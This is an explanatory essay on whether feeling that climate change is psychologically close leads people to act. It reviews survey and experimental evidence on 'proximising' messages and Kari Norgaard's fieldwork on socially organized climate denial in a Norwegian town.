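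Even among neighbours, most people can have a below-average risk. If one house on a street of ten is beside the river and has a 50% chance of flooding, and the other nine have a 5% chance each, the average is 9.5%. Nine households would then be correct to say that their risk is below average. Some bias is still likely, because the gap appeared in nearly every comparison and for many kinds of hazard, and researchers are unlikely to have surveyed people at lower risk almost every time.

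It is also uncertain how much of the pattern is due to place. Tvinnereim, Lægreid and colleagues (2020), in *Climate change risk perceptions and the problem of scale*, studied "spatial optimism", the tendency to see climate change as less threatening to oneself than to people further away. They found earlier evidence mixed and noted that the usual methods often fail to rule out other explanations. For example, a question that compares "you" with "people in Africa" changes distance, wealth and group size at once.

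The self–other gap is compatible with the polls in which people call climate change close. Those polls mostly ask whether it is happening now and in the respondent's own country, which concerns time, place and likelihood, whereas the gap concerns social distance. A typical European respondent may therefore be certain that climate change is already happening in their country and still expect other people to bear the worst of it.

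### Do people who feel distant do less?

Several of the questionnaire studies in Keller and colleagues' review found that people who saw climate change as more distant were less willing to cut emissions or to adapt. Two found no direct link with willingness to cut emissions, and others found that the link ran partly or wholly through factors such as concern or a feeling of responsibility. Keller and colleagues did not calculate an average correlation, because the studies measured distance in such different ways.

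The Groningen review also found mixed results. It reports "no consistent evidence," in a passage quoted by Lab Manager, that seeing climate change as distant hinders action. Inconsistent evidence doesn't show that there is no link, though. The two studies that found no direct link had 245 and 216 participants, and even a correlation of exactly zero in a sample that size is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.13 in either direction. Some of the disagreement between studies is probably noise.

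The British survey gives the most detail. Spence and colleagues measured willingness to act by asking people whether they were prepared to greatly reduce their energy use "to help tackle climate change". People were less prepared if they did not expect a big impact on people like themselves, doubted climate change, thought their local area was safe or expected the effects further in the future. Together, the distance questions explained 18% of the variation in how prepared people were.

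Concern seems to carry most of this link. Spence and colleagues combined their distance questions into one scale and tested whether distance goes with less concern and concern goes with more preparedness (a mediation analysis). Each extra point of distance went with 0.727 points less concern. Each extra point of concern, among people at the same distance, went with 0.596 points more preparedness. The path through concern is the product of the two:

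−0.727 × 0.596 = −0.433.

The total link between distance and preparedness was −0.573. About 76% of it (−0.433) passed through concern, and the remaining −0.140 did not.

The results fit two explanations equally well. Distance may lower concern, which then lowers action, or people who worry about climate change may come to see it as close. The questions about distance and concern also overlap. One measure of concern was how worried people were about effects on them personally, which is hard to separate from expecting a big impact on people like themselves. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that distance and concern may partly be the same thing.

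In one respect, people who saw climate change as distant were more willing to act. Those who thought it would mostly affect developing countries were slightly more prepared to cut their energy use, even after Spence and colleagues controlled for concern. The Groningen review found similar results elsewhere. Some people expected serious consequences for society but weak ones for themselves, and they strongly supported climate policy.

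Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant countries helps people act on their core values, as construal level theory would predict. But their analysis compared people who expected the same harm at home. Among them, anyone who also expects worse harm abroad thinks climate change is worse overall, and may also think it unfair that countries with low emissions suffer most. Either belief would be a simpler explanation for their motivation than distance itself.

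Distance can mean different things to different people, as a small Canadian study found. When researchers asked 25 residents to divide climate funds between countries, some gave more to countries that felt close, because they identified with them. Others gave more to the most distant country because it seemed the most vulnerable.

Closeness is also different from personal relevance. A grandmother who thinks of climate change mainly as a problem for 2080 may still find it very relevant because she pictures her grandchildren living through it. In a survey of 364 people in Ohio, closeness and relevance were separate factors, and people who found climate change more relevant were more concerned about it at every level of distance. The difference in concern was larger among those who felt distant from it.

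### Urgency, targets and meat

Most of these studies asked about intentions or general support, which people can express in a survey without giving anything up. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid (2021), in *Emphasizing Urgency of Climate Change Is Insufficient to Increase Policy Support*, also asked about policies that would visibly change people's lives. Keller and colleagues report samples of 4,225 Germans and 4,877 Americans, 9,102 in all, while the 2021 paper's abstract gives a total of 9,911 eligible voters.

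Fesenfeld and Rinscheid measured temporal distance with two statements, that climate change is already a serious problem today and that it will be one for future generations. They classed respondents who accepted both as perceiving high urgency, and those who accepted only the statement about the future as perceiving low urgency. Respondents did not have to choose between present and future harm, which avoids the problem with "mostly". Climate sceptics formed a separate group, so the high- and low-urgency groups can be compared without sceptics in either.

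Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, a press release about the study, reports that 80% of the Germans and 64% of the Americans saw climate change as a serious problem both now and for future generations, but that they were much less concerned about the consequences for themselves.

Fesenfeld and Rinscheid studied what predicted support for climate policies using sparse regression, a method that starts with many possible predictors and keeps the few that matter most. Perceived urgency was one of the main predictors of support for "low-cost" policies, such as long-term temperature and emissions targets. It did not predict more support for "high-cost" policies to reduce meat consumption or the use of fossil-fuel cars.

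They also ran an experiment in the same survey. Some respondents read about climate change as a present problem and others as a future one, and some in each group also read about why changes in consumption matter. Presenting the problem as more immediate raised neither support nor feelings of dread. The information about consumption did raise support for the costly policies.

Fesenfeld said in the Cell Press release that citizens "are not the main hindrance" to climate policy, and that transparent governments face a much smaller risk of a backlash. The results only partly support this. Explaining a policy made people like it more, but a large group who already thought the problem was urgent were no keener than others on giving up meat or petrol.

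If distance were what kept people from supporting climate policy, a sense of urgency should have raised support for both kinds of policy. It may not have done so because its effect is too weak to outweigh a visible cost. Or calling climate change urgent and supporting a target for 2050 may both express the same general attitude, so they go together without either causing the other. Support for a tax on steak is better evidence of what a person would accept, and it was not linked to urgency.

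### Does distance cause the difference?

Scepticism is the most obvious rival explanation, because many distance scales deliberately include it. In the British study, four of the nine questions in the combined distance scale were about whether climate change was happening, whether humans caused it, whether its seriousness was exaggerated and whether scientists agreed. People who doubt climate change therefore score as distant from it. They also have little reason to cut their energy use "to help tackle climate change", so the scale will predict their answer even if feeling distant plays no part.

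A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Treat the four questions about scepticism as one score and the five about time, place and social relation as another, and suppose that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that scepticism has a correlation of −0.4 with willingness to act and that the other score has none. If the scepticism score gets 4/9 of the weight and the other score 5/9, the correlation between the whole scale and willingness to act is

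(4/9 × −0.4) / √((4/9)² + (5/9)²) = −0.25.

A researcher would report a respectable link between psychological distance and action, even though time, place and social relation contributed nothing to it.

The real data are less extreme. In the British survey, respondents who expected little impact on people like themselves were less prepared to act, even after Spence and colleagues accounted for scepticism. So social distance may matter on its own, or it may reflect how serious people think the problem is.

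Political outlook could produce the same pattern. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a March 2026 Pew poll of 3,524 Americans in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more climate policy. In the YouGov poll, 73% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetime.

Suppose that the parties are equal in size and that, *within* each party, expecting catastrophe has nothing to do with supporting policy. Among people who expect to see catastrophe, support would be

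(0.73 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.31) / (0.73 + 0.20) = 75%.

Among everyone else it would be

(0.27 × 0.87 + 0.80 × 0.31) / (0.27 + 0.80) = 45%.

In this example, party alone produces a gap of 30 percentage points between people who see the threat as close and people who do not. The example combines two polls with an invented assumption about each party, but it shows that a strong correlation in a divided country is weak evidence that distance causes anything.

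Changes over time also suggest that politics affects how people see the threat. Between May and December 2025, the share of Republicans who told YouGov that climate change was likely to cause serious economic damage fell from 48% to 29%, though the danger itself had not decreased. The two polls' lists of outcomes differed, which may have affected the answers, but a shift in what Republicans hear from their own side is a more likely cause of such a large drop.

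Researchers can adjust for political outlook and environmental values, and distance is often a weaker predictor than other variables. This was true of support for policy in surveys from Australia, Switzerland and Britain. But if a flood makes climate change feel close to someone who then becomes an environmentalist, adjusting for environmentalism removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

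Following people before and after a disaster would be more informative than a single survey, but it also has problems. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and Newell thinks the Black Summer bushfires of 2019–20 are almost certainly part of the reason. The fires made climate change feel closer, but they also filled the news for months and frightened people. Newell doubts that calling this a reduction in psychological distance adds anything to the explanation.

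Whatever causes the correlation, distance cannot explain the inaction of people who already see the threat as close to them. If American voters are as likely as other adults to expect climate change to harm them personally (45%), then about 96% of those who expect harm are not taking part in a climate campaign, even if all of the 2% of voters who are taking part expect it. Feeling close to climate change might still make someone more likely to join a campaign, but something other than distance keeps nearly all of these people from joining.

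## Does making climate change feel closer lead people to act?

Presenting climate change as closer does very little, on average, to make people act on it. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*, combined 34 experimental studies with 57,855 participants and found an average effect of r = 0.03, or about d = 0.06. Some experiments found larger benefits, and a few found harm. Defenders of this approach reply that most of the messages did not make climate change feel much closer, and they are partly right.

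### How a proximising experiment works

Suppose 300 people in Ohio sign up for an online study. A computer randomly assigns half to read a news report about flooding in Ohio and half to read one about similar flooding in Indonesia. Everyone then rates how near climate change feels, so that the researchers can check whether the location of the flood affected that feeling. Participants also report whether they intend to drive less or eat less meat, and how strongly they support policies such as a carbon tax. In some studies of this kind, they also say whether they will donate part of their payment to an environmental charity.

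Researchers define near and far differently. Keller and colleagues found that the near version could be about the reader's community, region or country, and the far version about a foreign country or the whole world. The "distant future" was ten years away in one experiment and the end of the century in another. The whole world is an odd choice for the far version because it includes the reader's own town.

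Some experiments compare a story about local climate damage with a text unrelated to climate change, without testing a story about distant damage. Any effect could then come from reading about climate damage, wherever it happens.

Two floods in different places may also differ in how deadly they are or how vividly they are described. Eight of the experiments in the 2022 review avoided this problem by giving everyone the same scenario and changing only how far away it seemed. In some, participants scrolled across a map from their home to the Maldives. Zooming out the map shortened the scrolling distance and made the islands feel closer (d = 0.27 to 0.45).

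### What 51 experiments changed

Of the 51 experiments that Keller and colleagues reviewed, 23 measured whether they had changed felt distance or construal level. Thirteen of the 23 changed everything they targeted, seven changed part of it and three changed nothing. The other 28 didn't measure this, so their null results are hard to interpret.

The count of 13 out of 23 is less impressive than it sounds. About half of the 13 made a particular year or place feel closer, but someone who feels closer to the Maldives may not feel closer to climate change. Passing the check also requires only a statistically significant difference, which can be tiny in a large sample. In an experiment with 1,282 Americans, Chu and Yang (2020) shifted felt spatial distance by an amount that converts to about d = 0.13.

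The effects on action were inconsistent. Several experiments found stronger intentions to act in the near condition, but only three of those had changed how distant climate change felt. Many others found no difference in intentions or policy support. When policy support did differ, it was sometimes higher in the near condition and sometimes higher in the far one.

A few researchers varied how distant the policy was instead of how distant the damage was. When 3,587 Japanese residents chose between policy proposals, they preferred those with benefits that were sooner and closer to home, but a survey experiment with 1,714 Norwegians found more support for distant policies. Even the Japanese result gives little support to the usual advice that communicators should make climate change feel closer. People may prefer benefits that they will receive themselves, and a story about a local flood does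 not make the benefits of a carbon tax arrive sooner.

### No effect, a benefit and a reversal

*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) reports two experiments, one with 80 British students and one with 330 British residents. Participants read either a local or a global account of climate change. The local account did not increase support for climate policy or intentions to act.

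Participants who focused on distant impacts relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk and decided what to support, while those who focused on local impacts relied more on their fear. This pattern fits construal level theory, but it appeared only for the fear that participants reported, not when the researchers raised or lowered fear themselves. Something else about fearful people may therefore explain it.

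The experiments were also weak tests of whether closeness leads people to act. The first failed its manipulation check, and the second shifted felt distance by only about d = 0.2. If action changed by a quarter as much, the effect would be 0.05, too small to detect with 330 people.

Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) got a better result with videos that presented climate change to 333 Australians as either near or distant on all four dimensions at once. According to Keller and colleagues, the near group was more concerned and had stronger intentions to act, and concern explained part of the link between distance and intentions. The effects on felt distance convert to about d = 0.46 for social relation, 0.35 for place, 0.29 for likelihood and 0.20 for time, though the effect for time was not statistically significant.

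The advice to communicators depends on results like this one, but it is probably an overestimate, for the same reason as the early results on abstraction. With about 166 people in each group, an effect on intentions has to reach roughly d = 0.2 to be significant.

Halperin and Walton (2018) gave 655 Californians a text about climate change locally, one about it globally, or neither. Keller and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which reducing distance led to less pro-environmental behaviour and policy support. But the texts described different actions as well as different impacts, and the experiment did not separately check how distant climate change felt to participants. The result may have come from participants disliking the local actions, or finding them less worthwhile, rather than from the closeness of the damage.

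### From counting studies to averaging them

In their 2023 review, van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 30 studies that tried to make climate change feel closer. Grist reports that more than 80% of them found no evidence that the strategy worked. The outcomes measured included support for environmental policies, donations and lower-carbon habits such as driving less.

Meanwhile, communicators had widely adopted the strategy. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, recommends emphasizing local impacts, and UNSW illustrates this with the growing number of extreme heat days in a person's own town. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that only 6% of the guides that advised talking about local impacts mentioned the lack of solid evidence for doing so.

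We cannot tell from a count of failures whether an effect is zero or very small. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.06 and each experiment has 150 people in each of two groups. Only about 8% of such experiments, or two or three out of 30, would find a significant difference. At least 25 failures is therefore about what we should expect whether proximising has no effect or a very small one.

The meta-analysis by Langlais and colleagues is better evidence on this question because it averages effects instead of counting them. They estimate an effect of d = 0.06. If we picked at random one person who saw the closer version and one who did not, the first would score higher on climate action about 52 times in 100. A single experiment would need around 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Their checks for publication bias did not change the conclusion.

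Some messages may work better than the average effect suggests. The effects varied more between studies than chance would explain, and they were stronger when researchers changed several dimensions of distance at once, as Jones and colleagues did. In exploratory analyses, Langlais and colleagues found that proximising could have an effect above r = 0.10 (about d = 0.2) on personal intentions under the best conditions. That would be a worthwhile effect, but researchers who search for the best conditions after seeing the data will usually find some that look good by chance, and people don't always act on their intentions.

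### The 63-country test

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions to encourage climate action, using 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Behavioural scientists proposed the interventions and helped choose which to test. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One of the 11 interventions aimed to reduce psychological distance. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants read about recent natural disasters in their own country that climate change had caused, then wrote about climate change's impacts on their community. The organisers based this intervention on work by Jones and colleagues.

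| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Effect of the distance intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", rated from 0 to 100 | Up 2.3 points, the largest increase of the 11 |
| Policy support | Nine policies, including carbon taxes, rated from 0 to 100 | Increased, but less than the 2.6 points from the best intervention |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about meat and emissions on social media | Increased, but less than the 12.1 points from the best intervention |
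| Effortful behaviour | Up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, each of which paid for a tree | Appeared to decrease |

The increase in belief is well established but small. Vlasceanu and colleagues give a 94% chance that the true figure is between 1.6 and 2.9 points. An increase of 2.3 points is about d = 0.1, judging by the spread of control-group scores that Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues report. The control group read Dickens, so some of the increase may come from reading about disasters in general rather than from how close they were.

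Belief was already high, averaging 85.7, so many participants' scores had little room to rise. The distance intervention raised belief even among sceptics with scores below 35, but did little to increase their support for policy. It increased policy support mostly among people whose belief was already moderate or high.

The decrease in tree planting is the most worrying result for proximising, since this was the only outcome that required effort from participants. It could be an artefact of the survey, because the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people may have been tired or out of time when they reached the task. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five interventions increased tree planting, but reducing distance was not one of them.

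They also suggest that vivid reminders of the damage made planting a tree seem futile. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the distance intervention was both long and grim. It was also a poor test of whether anything could increase effort, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages and could not have planted more.

*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a related experiment, which gave a second task to 3,055 participants from six of the countries. In each of 24 rounds, participants could rest and earn a small donation, or click a set number of boxes on the screen and earn a larger one. The number of boxes ranged from 50% to 95% of the most they had managed in a trial run. Half of the rounds benefited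 a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and the other half a charity that provides food. Resting and clicking both took ten seconds, so participants could not save time by resting.

The control group worked more often for food than for the climate. The distance intervention removed this preference, raising choices to work for the climate by about 3.5 percentage points relative to choices to work for food. This is evidence that making climate change feel closer does not generally discourage people from making an effort.

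This evidence is not strong, however. Cutler and colleagues tested 11 interventions without adjusting the significance threshold for the number of tests, and the result for distance (p = 0.012) would not have passed a standard correction. They compared every intervention with the same group of 283 people, so if that group happened to favour the food charity, several interventions would look effective at once. The analysis included only about half of the eligible people who reached the task, mostly because the others missed too many rounds or misunderstood the instructions.

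### Why a closer threat may not lead to action

Many people may already feel close to climate change and learn nothing new from a local story, but this probably explains only a small part of the weak results. Some support for this explanation comes from an experiment with 193 students, in which South Koreans, who generally saw the future as closer than Americans did, responded less to changes in temporal distance. But around half of Americans do not expect climate change to harm them personally, so there is still room to make it feel closer to them. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid found that their messages about urgency worked no better on people who initially saw the problem as distant. Langlais and colleagues found that vulnerability to climate change did not explain why results differed between studies.

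A local story can also make the problem look smaller. Climate change threatens food supplies and coastlines all over the world, but a report about one town's flooded high street describes damage that better drainage might prevent. Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel (2019) showed some of 2,201 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area local maps of sea-level rise, but the maps did not change their willingness to pay for action. People on high ground can see from such a map that their own street will stay dry, which gives them less selfish reason to pay. If people in richer countries care partly because others will suffer more, focusing on local damage may remove one of their reasons to act.

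Fear is a third possibility, because frightened people who see nothing useful to do may try to avoid the subject. Keller and colleagues describe an analysis by Brügger (2013) in which local information raised people's sense of risk and their willingness to act, but people also disliked the information, and this dislike lowered both. An average effect near zero could therefore result from two larger effects that cancel out.

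An intervention can frighten people and still make them more willing to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults. The one that most increased intentions to act asked people to imagine themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and it increased both fear and anger. But an emotional reaction is not enough by itself. In *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both?* (Keller, 2023), people read about a flood either in a country they felt an affinity with or in one they did not. The choice of country affected their emotions but not their perception of risk, support for policy or behaviour.

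If people lack a useful response, communicators should give them one. Ben Newell of UNSW recommends strengthening people's beliefs that they can act and that their actions will work, partly by making low-carbon choices cheaper and easier. Sinclair's experiment better supports strengthening the belief that they can act. The two interventions that most increased people's confidence in their ability to act also raised their intentions to act. Participants who learned how much various actions reduce emissions rated those actions as more effective but did not intend to do more of them.

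Felt closeness might also be a result of action rather than a cause. Kris De Meyer, a researcher at King's College London, told Grist that people usually act first and then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. If so, changing how close the threat feels would not usually make people act.

Short messages rarely change behaviour much. No intervention in the 63-country test increased tree planting in the main analysis, and the best one for policy support added 2.6 points out of 100. When Vlasceanu's team asked academics and members of the public to predict the results for American participants, neither group accurately predicted the effects on behaviour. Proximising is not unusually weak for a short message, but an unusual number of guides recommend it.

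### Did the messages make climate change feel closer?

Defenders of proximising can accept these results and still argue that nobody has tested the idea properly. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *"Going the distance"?*, write that experiments often fail to make climate change feel substantially closer. *Whose house is on fire*, which reports experiments that varied social and temporal distance, likewise describes the effect on felt distance as inconsistent.

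The numbers support this reply. In their 2026 paper, Langlais and colleagues also combined 40 survey studies and found a correlation of −0.24 between distance and action. Assume that distance causes the whole of it. To produce the average experimental effect of 0.06, a typical message would have to reduce felt distance by

0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25 standard deviations.

That is well within the experiments' range, since Brügger and colleagues obtained about 0.2 and Jones and colleagues between 0.20 and 0.46. So the disappointing results do not refute the claim that distance holds people back. They would look much the same if distance mattered as much as the surveys suggest but the messages were weak, or if the messages worked twice as well but only half of the correlation was causal.

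Experiments that greatly changed felt distance could settle the matter, but few exist. Loy and Spence (2020) gave 508 British residents a text that presented climate change as near or distant, which shifted felt spatial distance by d = 0.87 and felt social distance by 0.47. If the survey correlation were fully causal, the larger shift should have raised intentions by about 0.2, which a sample of that size would detect roughly two times in three. Keller and colleagues list no significant effect on intentions for this study. However, half of the participants had watched a video meant to make them identify with people all over the world, and this reduced the difference between the near and distant texts. Wharton (2020) achieved a shift of about 0.9 with 152 British residents, and their intentions rose. Only one of the two studies found an effect on intentions, and both samples were modest, so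 the question remains open.

Some defenders of making climate change feel closer argue that the largest test supports their approach. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites the 63-country results because the distance intervention increased belief the most. It also counts the best intervention for policy support, writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult, as a way of reducing social distance.

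The second claim is doubtful. Sinclair's team tested a similar letter and found that it raised intentions, as well as anger, hope and determination. But neither the letter nor their other exercises in thinking about the future made climate change feel closer in time, place or social relation. An earlier experiment by Shrum (2021) found that writing such a letter did make climate change feel closer in time, so the evidence conflicts. Still, Sinclair's team showed that an intervention can raise intentions without making climate change feel closer, even when its designers expected it to work that way.

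The defenders' reply also supports the theory more than it supports the advice. If a few minutes of local news hardly change how close climate change feels, a charity that sends out local news should not expect to gain many activists. A long campaign might work better than a single text. Among 806 people recruited in South Dakota, those who had seen a local climate campaign differed in their concern and policy support from those who had not. But exposure was not randomized, and people who noticed the campaign may have already cared more about climate change.

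Langlais and colleagues recommend finding stronger ways to reduce psychological distance and combining them with help in turning intentions into behaviour. To test whether reducing distance contributes anything, a researcher would have to give all participants the same practical help, try to make the threat feel closer to only some of them, and check that it does.

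## What did fieldwork in a Norwegian town find?

Norgaard lived in a Norwegian town during the warm winter of 2000–01. People there knew about global warming and worried about it, but kept it out of their meetings and plans. She concluded that they could do this because they shared habits about what to pay attention to and what to discuss. Her study is the best-known evidence for socially organized denial of climate change. It also suggests that a community can make a threat feel distant even after it has arrived.

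### Why she chose Norway

Americans may fail to act on climate change because they don't know the facts, think scientists still disagree, lack time or money, or take little interest in politics. Norgaard chose Norway because these explanations are weaker there. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, a generous welfare state had spread the wealth, and they tied with Japan for the world's highest newspaper readership. The review *Living in Denial in Norway* (Skuce, 2013) adds that rural Norwegians had seen little of the organized climate misinformation that Americans had seen.

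She also had personal reasons. In *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, the climate researcher Hulme quotes her as saying that she is a third-generation Norwegian-American who speaks Norwegian and first lived in Norway as a teenager. Being an outsider also helped, because she could ask basic questions about local life that would have sounded odd from a neighbour.

She calls the town Bygdaby, an invented name. It had about 14,000 people, and she spent about a year there. (Hulme gives 12,000 people and ten months.) She went to meetings, read local and national newspapers, watched regional television and noted which topics never came up.

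Norgaard also interviewed 21 women and 25 men, from teenagers to people over sixty. They included farmers, students and shopkeepers, and supporters of six of the nine political parties active in the town. She looked for people who knew the community, differed from one another, could express their views well and got on with her. Because this was not a random sample, the interviews can show how some residents thought about global warming, but not what share of the town thought the same way.

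Each interview lasted one to two hours and began with questions about life in the town and the biggest challenges facing the community, the country and the world. People often did not mention global warming, and when they didn't, Norgaard asked about the strange weather. She waited until after that to ask whether they believed in climate change, whether they talked about it with friends and whether Norwegians had a responsibility to address it. This order let her see whether people raised the subject themselves. It also means that many people expressed concern only after she had steered them towards the subject.

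### A winter with no snow

Around Bygdaby, October 2000 was 4°C warmer than the 30-year average, November was 5°C warmer and December 1.5°C warmer. The first snow fell in late January, about two months late. The ski area opened on 26 December with a single 1,200-metre run made entirely of artificial snow. To make it, workers pumped water up the mountain and ran the snow machines around the clock for 14 days. The owner had spent 17 million kroner (about $1.8 million) on the equipment that year.

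The late opening delayed the winter wages of about three dozen resort employees and hurt hotels, shops and taxi drivers. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked out on it fell through and drowned.

Norgaard acknowledges that one warm winter does not prove the climate is changing, but her argument requires only that people connected the two. Frequent news about climate change helped them do so. She counted 34 stories about it in Norway's three largest newspapers between November and January. In November alone, the top four Norwegian papers printed twice as many stories on global warming as the top four American ones. Governments also held climate talks in The Hague, which failed, and the IPCC released a major report in January.

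By the time she arrived, however, the town had had years to get used to some of the damage. Ketil, who ran a small cultural institute, told her that anglers used to come by train to fish on the frozen lake and fill the hotel, but that the ice had not been safe for nearly ten years. (All the residents' names are invented.)

### What people said, and where they did not say it

Residents talked about the weather constantly and often used the word *klimaendring* (climate change). Eirik, a county employee in his fifties, said the winters of his childhood had been much colder and more stable. He connected the change to rising greenhouse gases and to news of drought and famine in Africa. Lars, a local politician, was sure that the climate was changing but not that pollution was responsible. "You have to choose who you trust," he said, adding that it would be wrong to take the chance.

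Yet Norgaard heard no discussion of global warming at the strategy meetings of political, volunteer and environmental groups she attended. Residents did not write letters to the editor about it, pressure politicians or cut down on fossil fuels, according to the publisher's summary of her book *Living in Denial* (Norgaard, 2011).

So the silence was partial. People could say that the winter was odd and even name climate change as the reason, as long as the remark remained small talk. She did not see anyone go on to discuss the causes of climate change or what the town or country should do.

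The environmental groups provide the strongest evidence, because they had an obvious reason to bring up climate change. It is less surprising that a volunteer group did not put it on its agenda.

The evidence from the local newspaper is less clear. Norgaard wrote in her 2006 article that the newspaper did not discuss global warming, but according to the summary of her book, local and national newspapers explicitly linked the warm winter to it. Perhaps the local paper mentioned the link in passing and never discussed it further. That would resemble the small talk, but it would be a weaker finding than complete silence.

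Silence can also keep itself going. Norgaard says in an article by the University of Oregon, where she now teaches, that people who do not hear friends and neighbours talk about climate change are less likely to mention it themselves. If so, a town could go quiet without anybody wanting it to. Suppose ten members of a club all worry about the warm winter, but each would bring it up only if somebody else did first. None of them speaks, and each thinks the other nine are not worried.

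### Double reality

Residents described a gap between what they knew and how they lived. Vigdis, a student, said that global warming frightened her when she sat down and thought about it, but did not enter her everyday life. One environmentally active man in his forties said that neither he nor anyone he knew was bothered by environmental problems from day to day. Kjersti, who taught at the agricultural school, said "We live in one way and we think in another" and called this a skill.

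Norgaard calls this double reality. One reality is the normal life of work, school and weekend skiing that people maintain together. The other includes melting ice caps, growing traffic and forecasts of the climate their grandchildren will live in. People know about both, but the second rarely affects what they do in the first.

She adapted the term from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who studied survivors of Hiroshima and later wrote about ordinary life under the threat of nuclear war. Lifton described the "absurdity of the double life", in which people know that they and everyone they love could die in a moment but carry on with their routines.

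Double reality describes the inaction but does not explain it. Almost everyone lives this way with some fact, such as their own death, and doing so is often sensible. To explain why global warming in particular stayed in the second reality, Norgaard had to identify what people did to keep it there.

### Her table of strategies

Norgaard sorts what she observed into interpretive strategies, which are stock stories, and cultural strategies, which are shared rules about what to notice, feel and say.

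| Group | Strategy | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Selective interpretation | Give events a meaning that feels better | Norwegians are a simple people, close to nature |
| Interpretive | Perspectival selectivity | View the problem from a flattering angle | "Norway is a little land" |
| Interpretive | Claims to virtue | Present an activity that adds to the problem as a way of solving it | "Gas plants are better than coal" |
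| Cultural | Norms of attention | Think mostly about certain times and places | The past feels present and the future vague |
| Cultural | Norms of emotion and conversation | Show and discuss only certain feelings | Stay optimistic, in control and "cool" |

#### Stories of national innocence

Residents, advertisers and the government all used a set of images that Norgaard calls "mythic Norway", which present Norwegians as honest, egalitarian, practical people with farming roots and a love of nature. Much of this may be accurate, and most of it has nothing to do with the climate. But Norgaard argues that the images keep attention on innocent parts of national life and away from Norway's role as a major oil exporter.

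The same images could also have the opposite effect. People who are proud of their closeness to nature have more reason to be upset when their country damages it, and campaigners could appeal to that pride. Norgaard found that residents were widely aware that Norway's growing oil industry conflicted with its green reputation, so the images at most made it easier not to dwell on the problem.

#### Comparison with America

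Perspectival selectivity, a phrase from the social psychologist Morris Rosenberg, often takes the form of telling stories about people who are worse off or behave worse. In Bygdaby those people were usually Americans. Skuce explains that Norgaard uses the Norwegian spelling, "Amerika", for the partly imaginary country residents had in mind, a land of Disneyland and reckless consumption. Some residents said that 70% of Americans valued their cars more than their families.

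Norwegian newspapers often reported that the United States had 4% of the world's people and produced 25% of its greenhouse gases. That makes the average American's emissions about six times the world average. Skuce puts Norwegian emissions at about 11 tonnes a person, or twice the world average. These are rough figures from different years, but they suggest that the average American emitted about three times as much as the average Norwegian. The statistic made Norway look good mainly because the newspapers didn't give the same figure for Norway.

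Residents told two other stories of this type. One was that Norway had been poor until recently and had suffered enough. The other was that Norway is a little land, so whatever it does hardly affects the world's climate.

Judged by emissions inside the country, the little-land story is largely true. It is much less true of oil. Skuce estimates that Norway produced about 150 barrels a year for each inhabitant. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the oil alone accounts for

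150 × 0.43 ≈ 65 tonnes per person,

or about six times what the average Norwegian emitted at home. Most of that oil was burned in other countries, whose emissions it also counts towards, so the two figures should not be added together. But a small country that produces this much oil has more influence than its population suggests.

#### Claims to virtue

Lifton used the phrase "claim to virtue" to describe how Nazi doctors justified killing sick prisoners as a compassionate way to stop disease spreading in the camps. Norgaard borrows it for any story in which people present an activity that adds to a problem as helping to solve it. She found two such stories about Norwegian energy.

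The first was about new gas-fired power stations. In the 1990s the government and energy companies began to justify them by arguing that gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal. They said Norway could sell the extra electricity abroad and so reduce the world's emissions, even though its own would rise.

This claim could be true. A gas plant emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal plant for the same amount of electricity, so a new gas plant lowers total emissions if more than about half of its output replaces coal power, and raises them if less does. Norway's electricity came almost entirely from hydropower, so the new plants could replace coal only in other countries. Norgaard does not estimate how much coal they would have replaced.

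The second story was, in effect, that pumping more oil was good for the climate. In a 1996 report, a forum of government, industry and interest groups argued that cutting Norwegian production would raise the price of oil and make coal more competitive. The forum also argued that Norway emitted less than other producers for each unit of oil it extracted.

This story is weaker than the one about gas. Most of the emissions from a barrel come from burning it, and those emissions are much the same wherever the oil comes from. Supporters of the price argument also left out that if less Norwegian oil would raise the price, more of it would lower the price, and people would then burn more oil.

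A claim to virtue can therefore be partly correct and still convenient. Norgaard's evidence for these two stories comes mainly from official arguments and from Hovden and Lindseth's analysis of Norwegian climate policy. She reports that people in Bygdaby used them too, but her 2006 article quotes no resident doing so, so it is hard to tell how much the stories mattered in the town.

### What the town had learned to notice

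The cultural strategies don't require any argument about climate policy. They draw on Zerubavel's account of "optical socialization", his term for how people learn what not to notice. Most people never decide for themselves whether feeding the dog comes before feeding the homeless. *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change* (Norgaard, 2009) quotes Zerubavel's example that people learn this only by growing up in a society.

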